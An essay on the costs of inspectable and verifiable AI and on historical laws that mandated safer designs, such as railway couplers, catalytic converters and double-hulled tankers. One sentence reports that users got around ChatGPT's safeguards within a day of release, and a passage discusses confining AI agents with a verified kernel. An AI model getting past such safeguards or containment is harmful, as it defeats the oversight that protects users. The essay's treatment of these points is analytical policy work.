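Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, notes that engineers considered them inferior to other designs and attributes their dominance largely to early adoption and heavy development by the US Navy, which wanted reactors for submarines. Light water therefore had a long head start when a civilian market appeared. According to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*, Admiral Hyman Rickover's team adapted a naval design for the civilian plant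 at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and had it running within four years of breaking ground. Yet Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* points out that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors had seemed likely to dominate.

The case is encouraging for anyone who wants governments to buy safer AI, because the Navy, a single customer with special requirements, set the reactor industry's direction for decades without penalizing the alternatives. But the Navy was choosing a submarine engine, and the design that suited it was not necessarily the safest to build near a city. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* goes further than Cowan, claiming that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. That is difficult to prove because the alternatives never built up a comparable operating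 record.

### Redirecting research

Temporary intervention can have a permanent effect on research. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that uses clean and dirty machines. Scientists choose which kind to improve, and each success makes a machine better by a fixed percentage, so research builds on what already exists. Scientists seek profit in the larger market, which at first is for dirty machines because they are more advanced. Their work increases the lead of dirty machines, and without intervention the economy heads for environmental disaster.

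A tax on dirty production and a subsidy for clean research can move scientists from dirty to clean technology. Once clean machines are good enough, they have the larger market, and scientists keep working on them without a subsidy. As a simplified example, suppose dirty machines start out twice as productive, and each year of research makes whichever kind scientists work on 10% more productive. If all the scientists switch to clean machines now, those machines catch up in just over seven years. If the government waits five years before acting, catching up takes just over twelve years from the switch.

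Acemoglu and colleagues recommend using both a tax and research subsidies, because a tax high enough to redirect research by itself would needlessly damage current production. The equivalent for AI would be to make developers pay for the harm they cause now and to fund research on inspectable designs separately. Economists have tested whether inventors respond to such incentives, notably with car patents.

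The policy can be temporary only if clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes. If they are weaker substitutes, it has to be permanent. Renewable electricity does the same job as electricity from coal if people can store and transport it efficiently. A readable formula for scoring loans likewise does much the same job as a neural network, but no inspectable system comes close to doing the job of a general-purpose chatbot. The model therefore gives much more reason for hope about particular uses than about the frontier.

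It also assumes that dirty machines stop improving when scientists stop working on them. An opaque AI system could keep improving because its owner can afford more chips. If cheaper chips alone made it 10% better each year, ten years of redirected research in the example would leave the gap unchanged. The policy works only if the inspectable design can also make good use of those chips.

### The hardware lottery

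Cheaper chips help some designs more than others. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks are one of her main examples. Researchers had worked out the key methods by the end of the 1980s, but the networks became dominant only in the 2010s, after people began to train them on graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012, training a network to recognise cats took 16,000 ordinary processor cores. A year later, researchers did it with two such cores and four graphics chips.

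Hooker's argument complicates Sutton's lesson, because chip makers' choices partly determine which methods can exploit computing power. They now design chips for the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. A system that works through many small, varied logical steps would gain much less from those chips, though it might do well on different ones.

A legal requirement for inspectable systems could create a market for chips suited to them, but that market would have to be large enough to repay the cost of designing the chips. A rule that covered only hiring software probably wouldn't create enough demand. Some inspectable designs may need no special hardware, in which case the hardware lottery does not explain why they perform worse.

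### Whether inspectable AI has a learning curve

Early demand for inspectable systems has a lasting effect only if using them makes later ones better or cheaper. There are reasons to expect this. A bank with a readable lending model can find and correct the rule that caused a bad decision, and the next bank can start from the corrected model. Engineers who verify software can reuse parts of earlier proofs.

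But Arthur's mechanism requires each adoption to benefit later adopters. An improvement to a general-purpose opaque model reaches all its customers at once, whereas rules for judging loan applications don't help diagnose pneumonia. If every industry builds its own inspectable system from scratch, dozens of systems that each improve slowly may have to compete with one that improves quickly. Demand in one industry would help the others mainly through shared tools, such as software that learns readable rules from data or checks proofs.

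It also matters whether inspectability has to be worked out once or again for each generation of AI. Error-correcting codes largely solved the problem of noisy signals, and engineers have used them with little overhead ever since. Computer security, by contrast, needs new work whenever the underlying systems change. If each more capable generation of AI needs a new readable structure, the government will have to support inspectable designs indefinitely. The models of lock-in and redirected research assume that technologies improve with use or research, so they are not evidence that inspectable AI would improve this way. Testing that would require measuring the performance gap repeatedly, on the same tasks, as more firms adopted inspectable systems.

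### Rivals outside the rule

A penalty also has to work when it does not apply to some competitors. Some laws cover foreign firms that sell into a country, but not what those firms do elsewhere.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) consider an extreme case in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

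Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts safety slightly is more likely to win, but it also adds to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway. These effects balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*),

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity (*e* = 1), the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk altogether. If two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival has more reason to cut corners.

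The model has no regulator, but its assumptions imply that regulating only one of the two hostile teams would still make disaster less likely. If a law forces one team to choose full safety, the other does best by maximizing *s* × (1 − *s*²/2), where *s* is its own safety level. It therefore sets its safety at about 0.82. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%, even though the unregulated team wins two races in three.

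The free team is this careful only because a disaster would wipe out its winnings. If it cared only about finishing first, it would take no precautions, win every race and cause a disaster every time. One-sided regulation therefore works much better against dangers to the developer than against dangers to other people.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that cutting corners always helps a team win and that only one team can win. They suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. A safe design with almost no performance penalty would fit that description, so research that reduces the performance penalty of safe designs would help even where no law applies.

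*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) finds that blanket penalties can do harm. Suppose that, in its model of a short race, unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development. The developers as a group then do better by taking risks if the chance of disaster is below 33%, and they choose safety without any rule if it is above 78%. Between these figures, competition pushes them into risks that they would all be better off avoiding. Results are better when developers can sign mutual safety pledges and face penalties only for breaking them. But the paper measures welfare by the developers' own payoffs, and a developer loses only its winnings in a disaster. A government that counted harm to the public would want to intervene at much lower levels of risk.

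Arbel and Tokson argue that competition between countries is not a race, because it has no finish line and knowledge spreads quickly. For example, OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had one four months later. They accept that a lead can last for decades when it depends on manufacturing skill, as it does for the machines that print advanced chips. They doubt that a self-improving AI system would secure a lasting lead, but that is much less certain.

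If Arbel and Tokson are right, a country loses little by accepting a short delay for safety. But they also argue that AI products have few of the network effects that keep customers with a market leader, so a safer design that got ahead with government help could lose its customers just as easily. The quick spread of knowledge helps safer designs more, since other countries could copy a good one. In a 2009 version of their pollution model, Acemoglu and colleagues found that regulation in rich countries alone might prevent a global disaster, again provided clean and dirty inputs were close substitutes.

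### What safety rules cost in a race

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety rules would cost 1–2% as much as a training run. It starts from the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, which it puts at $5m and $15m a year. It allows $25m for a large developer to do similar work, or 0.1% of a $25bn training run. People at AI companies suggested ten times that, or 1%, to account for delay and complexity, and the essay adds perhaps another 1% for future rules such as outside audits. If America has ten times as much computing power as China, a 2% cost reduces its effective lead to about 9.8 times. Selling China advanced chips could reduce it to about two times.

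*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replies that a company's direct spending on compliance is a poor measure of how much the rules slow it down. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but the essay argues that the department burdens the business by far more than that. Rules also tend to accumulate. The objection is reasonable, though the Facebook example does not measure the slowdown, and the essay acknowledges that lawyers may prevent enough trouble to justify the burden.

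A rule requiring a different architecture could cost far more than one requiring testing and disclosure. If an inspectable system needed twice as much computing power to match an opaque one, a tenfold lead in computing power would shrink to fivefold, and if it needed ten times as much, the lead would disappear. Limiting the rule to particular uses would protect frontier development, but it would put the cost on businesses that apply AI, and *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* expects China to compete hardest in applications.

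### Tax credits for safety

Subsidies avoid the complaint that safety rules handicap domestic firms. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) argues that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capabilities research unprofitable. It proposes a tax credit for AI safety research, incentives for consumers who buy secure AI products, and the recovery of tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. An earlier draft, which TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* summarises, also included escalating tax penalties for non-compliance.

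With no liability, the government would have to pay the firm in the running example just over $1m a year now, and just over $8m a year by year three, to sell the inspectable design. A sales subsidy therefore faces the same growing gap as a penalty, but taxpayers bear the cost. A research credit is more likely to be temporary, because the research could improve the inspectable design itself.

The effect of a tax credit for safety research depends on which research qualifies. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* describes a lot of AI safety work as ordinary engineering that makes products reliable. A broad credit would pay companies for work they would have done anyway, most of it on opaque models. A credit restricted to research on inspectable or verifiable designs would do more to change what companies build, but tax officials would need a way to tell which projects qualify.

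## Experiments on what inspectable and provable AI designs cost

The running example assumed that an inspectable design sacrifices $1m of a product's $10m value, but real sacrifices vary enormously. On tables of data, the best inspectable models are about as accurate as opaque ones. For language models, one way of making the internal workings readable multiplies computing costs by 100 to 1,000, and another by about ten. A third is much cheaper but makes only the last step readable. No general-purpose AI system has a proof of safety, so nobody knows what such a proof would cost.

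### Tables of data

Much commercial AI makes predictions from tables, such as a bank's table with a row for each borrower and columns for income, debts and missed payments. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that it is a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She wrote that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the columns are meaningful and the data has been properly prepared.

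Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions and that draws on more than 130 factors. A model with three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A computer found these rules by searching for the list that best balanced accuracy against length.

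COMPAS is a weak test of opaque machine learning because experts designed it by hand and, as Rudin says, people could probably interpret it if its owner published it. Comparisons with the strongest opaque methods are more informative. Across 40 datasets, *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports a mean AUC of 0.9188 for explainable boosting machines, 0.9174 for LightGBM and 0.9168 for XGBoost. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. LightGBM and XGBoost are opaque methods that add up the outputs of many decision trees. An explainable boosting machine learns a separate curve for each column of data, plus some for pairs of columns, so a reader can see, for example, how much a patient's age raised the score.

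Inspectable models can also run faster. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found that an explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430 on heart-disease screening, while four opaque models scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. The inspectable model took 0.1 seconds to assess 88,413 people. TabICL, a large pre-trained network and the most accurate of the five, took over 19 minutes on a graphics chip.

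Not every interpretable model does this well. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, scored 0.358 on one dataset where XGBoost scored 0.974. On the same data, a decision tree scored 0.932 and XNNTab, a neural network adapted to be interpretable, scored 0.955. The best interpretable model beat XGBoost or came within 0.02 of it on six of the seven datasets, and trailed it by 0.064 on the other. So Rudin's claim holds for most of these problems if the developer picks a good interpretable method.

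"Readable" models range from three rules that a person can memorise to dozens of curves, which are too many to memorise. The more compact models in the 40-dataset comparison trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points of AUC. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very sparse models took significantly longer to train. Rudin accepted that good interpretable models take extra computation and expertise, but considered this a much smaller problem than using a flawed model in a high-stakes decision.

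She also argued that such tests understate the value of readable models because they hold the data fixed. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But reading the models revealed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how it arose, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin argues that companies sell opaque models even when the accuracy gap is small because they can charge for every prediction from a secret model, while anyone could copy three published rules. In the choice condition, *V* − *W* can therefore be large for the seller even if the two designs are equally accurate, and better interpretable methods will not remove that difference.

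Rudin therefore proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid an opaque model when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. Developers could receive a lump sum for creating interpretable models and release them to the public. As a milder alternative, she suggested requiring sellers of opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The ban would not reduce accuracy for users, since it applies only when an equally accurate substitute exists. But a company that profits from secrecy has little reason to search hard for that substitute, so someone else would have to find it.

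### Language models with readable circuits

Language models are much harder to make inspectable, because they work on raw text rather than data columns with known meanings. In an ordinary transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, each neuron has many connections and can take part in many unrelated computations.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with almost all of these connections removed. They started with a full network. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of it and set the rest to zero, gradually keeping fewer over the first half of training. The sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand.

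The models learned to write Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it, by freezing as many of the network's parts as possible at their average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones they found in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One circuit determines whether quoted text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another responds differently to single and double marks. A later part of the network uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal to copy its type.

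Another circuit keeps track of nested brackets by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this structure alone that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close the brackets wrongly. The prediction was correct, which is good evidence that they understood the circuit. Long lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability.

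Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At 100 times, the $25bn training run in the previous section would cost $2.5 trillion. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement but doubt that sparse models will ever approach the efficiency of ordinary ones. They consider it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model this way. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and interpreting each circuit by hand took a researcher about a day.

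Follow-up work has made sparse models easier to read and found a cheaper alternative. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) restrict the signals that pass between weights instead of the weights themselves. At each layer, their ParityTransformer represents its internal state with a few features from a very large fixed list, and the next computation receives only those features. Storing such a long list would normally take too much memory, so the chip calculates each feature from its number when needed.

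A ParityTransformer with 1.3 billion parameters costs an estimated 8 to 14 times as much to train as an ordinary model of similar ability. It was trained on 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to match an ordinary model trained on 3 billion, and it scored slightly higher on two standard language tests. It is harder to interpret than a sparse-weight model, because readers can see which features are active but still have to work out what each one means and how the network combines them. Both methods are far from commercial use. Mack and colleagues describe their models as GPT-2 scale, the scale of a language model from 2019.

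### Language models with built-in concepts

Another approach makes a model base its answer on concepts that people have named in advance. Early versions of these concept bottlenecks let no other information through, which hurt performance. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), newer hybrids recover some of that performance by adding a second pathway for information that the named concepts don't capture.

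The start-up Guide Labs used a hybrid design for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that it released in February 2026. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the company labelled over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts. A layer near the end of the model turns its internal state into a sum of concepts. The score of each possible output word is then exactly

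score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

A user can see which concepts raised a word's score and can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Steerling and for ordinary models of about the same size.

| Model | Average of seven tests | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
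| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that Steerling comes within about 10% of the other models on average, although each of those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power as Steerling. OLMo 2, however, is almost 16 points ahead. The models also differ in their training data and methods, so the table cannot show how much of any gap the concept layer causes.

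The company's experiments on smaller models are a better test. It trained ordinary models and matching ones with a concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer made only a small difference to how quickly performance improved with more computation. If this holds for much larger models, it contradicts the claim in the competitiveness argument that readable structure limits what a system gains from computing power. But the company was testing its own design, and the smallest models distort the trend. The concept layer made up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and only 4% in Steerling, so it put small models at a disadvantage that shrank as model size increased.

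Steerling is also less inspectable than the equation makes it seem. The concept layer comes after the transformer, so a user can see that a concept raised a word's score but not how the transformer arrived at the concept. About 88% of the score comes from concepts, but that includes the unnamed ones. A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to produce the right labels could make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts don't drive its decisions. The sum guarantees that each concept affects the output, but not that its label is accurate. Guide Labs had another language model rate how well the concepts' most closely associated words fitted their labels, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

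In these experiments, the more of a model's computation a person can follow, the greater the model's disadvantage. A law that only required language models to be "interpretable" would probably lead companies to choose something like a concept layer, because it is by far the cheapest way to comply.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Even a fully readable system can contain a fault that its readers miss. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI should have to provide mathematical guarantees. The scheme needs a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or at least a limit on the probability that it won't.

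For an AI that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, the world model would be a set of equations for how power stations, cables and customers behave. The specification might require the chance of a blackout to stay below one in a million per day. The verifier would check every instruction the AI could give, including ones that no tester had thought of.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide this confidence. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory. Dalrymple and colleagues also predict, without measurements, that guaranteed safe AI could plausibly stay competitive with AI that has no guarantees.

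Critics doubt that anyone can specify the world well enough. A proof covers only what is in the world model, so a proof about a power grid doesn't cover cyberattacks if the equations leave them out. For a general-purpose assistant, the specification might have to define harm and causation, which Dalrymple and colleagues admit is difficult. They suggest defining harm separately for each use, or checking against several specifications at once. That seems workable for a power grid but much less so for a chatbot that will discuss any topic.

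AI can help write specifications, but not yet reliably. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that when language models translate plain English into a formal planning language, over 90% of the results are grammatically correct but only 25% to 34% have the right meaning. If the meaning is wrong, a verifier would prove the wrong thing and give people unwarranted confidence. The survey also found that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, far fewer than long software projects require.

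Some of the criticism is theoretical. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that for any fixed verification system, there is a level of complexity beyond which it cannot certify behaviour, even if that behaviour follows the rules. A regulator could still refuse anything without a certificate, and developers would have to build systems simple enough to earn one. Nobody knows how much performance this would sacrifice. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates the limit with a physicist who can write a program to steer a rocket, but not one that reproduces how she recognises her mother.

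### ARIA and LawZero

Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple led at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest test of these ideas. It planned to fund one team to develop the machine learning that the scheme needs. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists the budget for this work as £18m. ARIA cancelled this part shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) explained that AI was improving so quickly that many of the necessary capabilities would probably arrive without its help, and that it would more likely than not have failed to find a suitable team.

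The programme now concentrates on mathematical tools for checking systems, with cybersecurity as the main application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* also names grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trial design as possible uses. These are all bounded problems, so success would support only the claim that safer designs can win particular markets. The cancellation means that an experiment that might have measured the cost of guaranteed safe AI never took place, but it isn't evidence that the cost is too high.

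LawZero, a Canadian nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a "Scientist AI" that makes honest predictions about the world and has no goals of its own. In its view, most of the danger from advanced AI comes from systems that have their own goals. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a mathematical safety case for the idea. A safety case can show why such a system would be safe if the case's assumptions hold, but not how well the system would perform compared with a commercial assistant.

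Many customers want an AI that acts for them, and a pure predictor does not, which makes it harder to sell. LawZero suggests that its system could oversee other companies' AI agents. The system might sell in that role, but only as an added safeguard.

### What it cost to prove an operating-system kernel correct

There is better evidence on the cost of proving ordinary software correct, and trains and aircraft already use verified software. The standard benchmark is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls other programs' access to the computer's memory and devices. Its developers proved that the code meets its specification exactly. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) reports that proving the 8,500 lines of code took about 12 person-years and cost an estimated $350 a line, or about $3m in total.

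A large AI developer could easily afford $3m, but *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* reports that the effort of proof grows with the square of the size of the specification. A system with a specification ten times as large as seL4's would therefore take about 1,200 person-years to verify. If engineers could split it into ten independent modules, each as complex as seL4, the total would be about 120. This tenfold reduction is one reason to design systems for verification from the start.

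These figures are a guide to the cost of formally verifying the software around a neural network. They do not apply to the network itself, which has no readable code to compare with a specification. A verified kernel could stop an AI agent from reaching files or networks it has no permission to use, whatever the agent tries. This containment is valuable, but it does not make the agent itself more predictable.

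### AI that writes proofs

AI may be able to do much of the expensive work of writing proofs. This task suits an untrustworthy system unusually well, because a small checking program can reject any mistake, even if the system that wrote the proof is opaque. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), coding agents could make verification practical for many infrastructure components that were previously too expensive to prove secure.

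Results from early 2026 were promising but incomplete. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang et al., 2026) describes AutoReal, which uses a language model to prove theorems about seL4 and similar software, and reports a success rate of 53.88% in one test. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that existing language models failed to prove a representative seL4 theorem, even after several rounds of error messages. In April, *PROMISE* (2026) concluded that such methods were still far from able to handle large verification projects. AI is improving fast enough that these results may already understate what it can do.

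A 54% success rate would cut labour costs by less than 54%, because the remaining theorems are probably the hardest. The choice condition depends only on the absolute difference in cost between the two designs, which could still shrink a lot even if AI makes ordinary programming cheaper at the same rate. If both verified and unverified code became 90% cheaper, the extra cost of verification would also fall by 90%, and a much smaller liability would offset it.

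Cheap proofs also weaken the link between safety and weak performance. An opaque system with more computing power could write more proofs, and the resulting software would be verifiable. More computing power could therefore help produce safer software, whereas in the competitiveness argument it benefits only opaque systems. People would still have to decide what the software should do, and the poor results on translating plain English suggest that this work could become the main expense.

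### Whether the safer designs cause less harm

All these experiments measure accuracy, computing power or labour, which helps to estimate *V* − *W*. The choice condition also depends on *p* − *q*, the difference in how often the two designs cause harm, but there is almost no evidence on this difference. Two models with the same average accuracy can make different mistakes, and people may catch more of the mistakes made by a model they can read.

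Rudin estimated that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of COMPAS forms will contain a mistake, because each form has over 130 entries. The three-rule model needs only age, sex and number of prior offences, so about 3% of its forms would contain a mistake. Not every typing error changes a prediction, and the benefit comes from having fewer inputs, which an opaque model could also have. To estimate *p* − *q* properly, researchers would need to give similar organisations equally accurate readable and opaque models for the same job, then count the harmful decisions that nobody caught in time.

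## Historical cases in which law favoured the costlier, safer design

Nobody has yet compared the harm caused by readable and opaque AI systems doing the same job, but records from older industries show what happened when a law favoured a safer design. In the United States, automatic railway couplers, catalytic converters, double-hulled oil tankers and airbags became standard. Table saws with blades that stop when they touch skin did not, and rules requiring chemical plants to look for safer designs mostly led them to add alarms and valves instead.

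### Couplers and brakes on American railways

In the 1880s, railway workers joined most American freight cars with a link and pin. A man stood between two cars while one was moving, guided an iron link into place and dropped a pin through it. To slow the train, brakemen climbed along the roofs and turned a handbrake on each car. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) reports that one trainman in nine was injured in 1893 and one in 115 died.

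Safer designs already existed. Ely Janney's coupler locked automatically when two cars met, and George Westinghouse's air brake let the driver stop the whole train from the locomotive. *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman, 1984) reports that over 90% of passenger cars had automatic air brakes by 1889, but fewer than 8% of freight cars did. According to *The Strongest Handshake In The World*, in Invention & Technology, railway managers kept link-and-pin couplers because fitting new ones to thousands of cars would have been very expensive, and replacing injured workers cost less.

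Railway managers were probably right that new couplers would cost them more than compensating workers' families. Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, estimates that a worker's death cost a railway perhaps $200, because courts usually blamed the victim or a fellow employee. At that rate, the 310 coupling deaths of 1893 cost the entire industry about $62,000, or about six cents for each of the country's more than one million freight cars. ORHF, a railway heritage organisation, cites an estimate that one large railway spent about $60,000 a year just on replacement links and pins. Even liability ten times as high wouldn't have covered the cost of new couplers.

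A railway also gained little by switching alone. Companies constantly exchanged freight cars, and an automatic coupler was of limited use if the next car had a link and pin. Usselman attributes much of the delay in fitting air brakes to this need for industry-wide coordination. Western railways, which crossed mountains and were linked by common ownership, adopted the brakes earlier. According to Stanford University's *Chapter 7*, a set of notes to a railway history, 75–80% of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had air brakes by 1891.

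The U.S. Safety Appliance Act of March 1893 gave railways until January 1898 to put automatic couplers on all cars in interstate traffic and power brakes on enough of them for the driver to control each train. The fine was $100 per violation, so hauling one illegal car could cost a railway half as much as it paid when a worker was killed. Railways could refuse other companies' cars that lacked the equipment. Workers hurt by an illegal car could sue even if they had known about the defect. The regulator extended the deadline to August 1900 after many railways said that the depression of the 1890s had left them unable to pay.

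Almost every railway eventually complied. Webb's *The Economics Of Railroad Construction* records automatic couplers on under 8% of equipment in 1889 and 99.3% in 1910. The table uses McDonald's figures for trainmen killed or injured while coupling and uncoupling cars.

| Year | Killed | Injured | Killed per 1,000 trainmen | Injured per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
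| 1894 | 181 | 5,539 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1899 | 180 | 5,055 | 1.01 | 28.3 |
| 1901 | 163 | 2,377 | 0.78 | 11.4 |
| 1908 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

The injury rate fell by 60% between 1899 and 1901, as the final deadline passed, which is good evidence that the Act made a difference. The Act probably contributed less to the big drop between 1893 and 1894, when the deadline was still years away and the economy had just entered a depression. Accidents tend to fall in a depression because traffic is lighter and there are fewer new recruits.

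The railways might have switched eventually without a law. Aldrich writes that they began to install the new equipment after 1888 because it raised productivity as well as safety. By 1910, Webb thought there was no need to argue for air brakes, since heavy or fast trains would be unsafe without them. Usselman cites an economic historian who found that air brakes raised productivity much less than steel rails did, but adds that managers at the time didn't know what the gains would be. The safer design may therefore have been worth the money once every railway had it, even though it was a poor investment for any railway that switched alone. A mandate is especially helpful then, because it gives every railway the same deadline.

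In 1908 the Supreme Court made the law stricter by ruling that a railway with a defective coupler was liable even if it had taken reasonable care of its equipment. Juries therefore did not have to decide whether choosing the old design was negligent.

### Catalytic converters and unleaded petrol

Congress knew in 1893 that automatic couplers worked. In 1970 it went further with the Clean Air Act, which the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) describes as technology-forcing. A technology-forcing standard is a legal requirement that products on the market cannot yet meet, imposed so that industry will develop ones that can. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973), cars of the 1975 model year had to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel than 1970 cars.

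Manufacturers met the standard mainly with the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe where metals such as platinum help turn these gases into carbon dioxide and water. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* credits Eugene Houdry with inventing it and says California pushed manufacturers towards it before the federal rules took effect. But nobody had shown that converters could be used on millions of cars for years. John German, a former official of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), told Hagerty, a motoring publication, that converters seemed like "black magic" to car companies.

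Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, a collection of industry warnings, quotes Lee Iacocca of Ford calling the bill a threat to the entire American economy. A General Motors vice president told Congress in 1972 that fitting catalytic converters to all 1975 models could conceivably stop production completely.

Five manufacturers asked the EPA to suspend the 1975 standard. The agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, first refused, but a federal court told him to reconsider. In April 1973 he gave them an extra year, as Time reported, and set weaker interim limits for 1975. The interim limits were stricter in California, so companies had to start using converters there. That December, during the oil crisis, senators debated keeping the interim limits for 1976 and 1977, and the Congressional Record records an energy official's support. Cars did not have to meet the full standard until the early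 1980s.

Even the weaker limits led manufacturers to fit converters to most new American cars from the 1975 model year, and production continued. The precious metals in converters added to the price of a car, but converters also let engineers retune engines they had adjusted to meet earlier limits, which recovered some fuel economy.

Lead in petrol ruins catalytic converters by coating the catalyst, so the EPA also required larger filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974. Without that rule, drivers would have bought cars they could not fuel properly. The rule also helped to greatly reduce lead in the air. According to an article reposted by e-mc2.gr, the air in Los Angeles had 50 times as much lead in the 1970s as it does today, though other restrictions on lead contributed to the fall.

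The catalytic converter was an added safeguard that cleaned up pollution the petrol engine still produced. Carmakers could therefore keep their factories, suppliers and main product, which made compliance much easier than switching to electric or steam cars would have been. Requiring filters on opaque AI would be similar, but requiring developers to replace opaque AI with inspectable designs would be more like banning petrol engines. The Clean Air Act provides no evidence that such a ban would have worked in 1975.

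### Double-hulled oil tankers

The double-hull requirement for oil tankers is the best example of a law that changed a product's basic structure. A single-hulled tanker has one layer of steel between the oil and the sea, while a double-hulled tanker has two layers with an empty space between them. A minor grounding or collision may therefore break the outer layer without spilling oil. The second hull requires more steel and leaves less room for cargo.

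Buyers had no reason to pay for double hulls. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) describes tanker transport as an essentially uniform service. The same oil arrives whichever ship carries it, and much of the damage from a spill falls on fishermen and coastal towns that had no say in choosing the ship.

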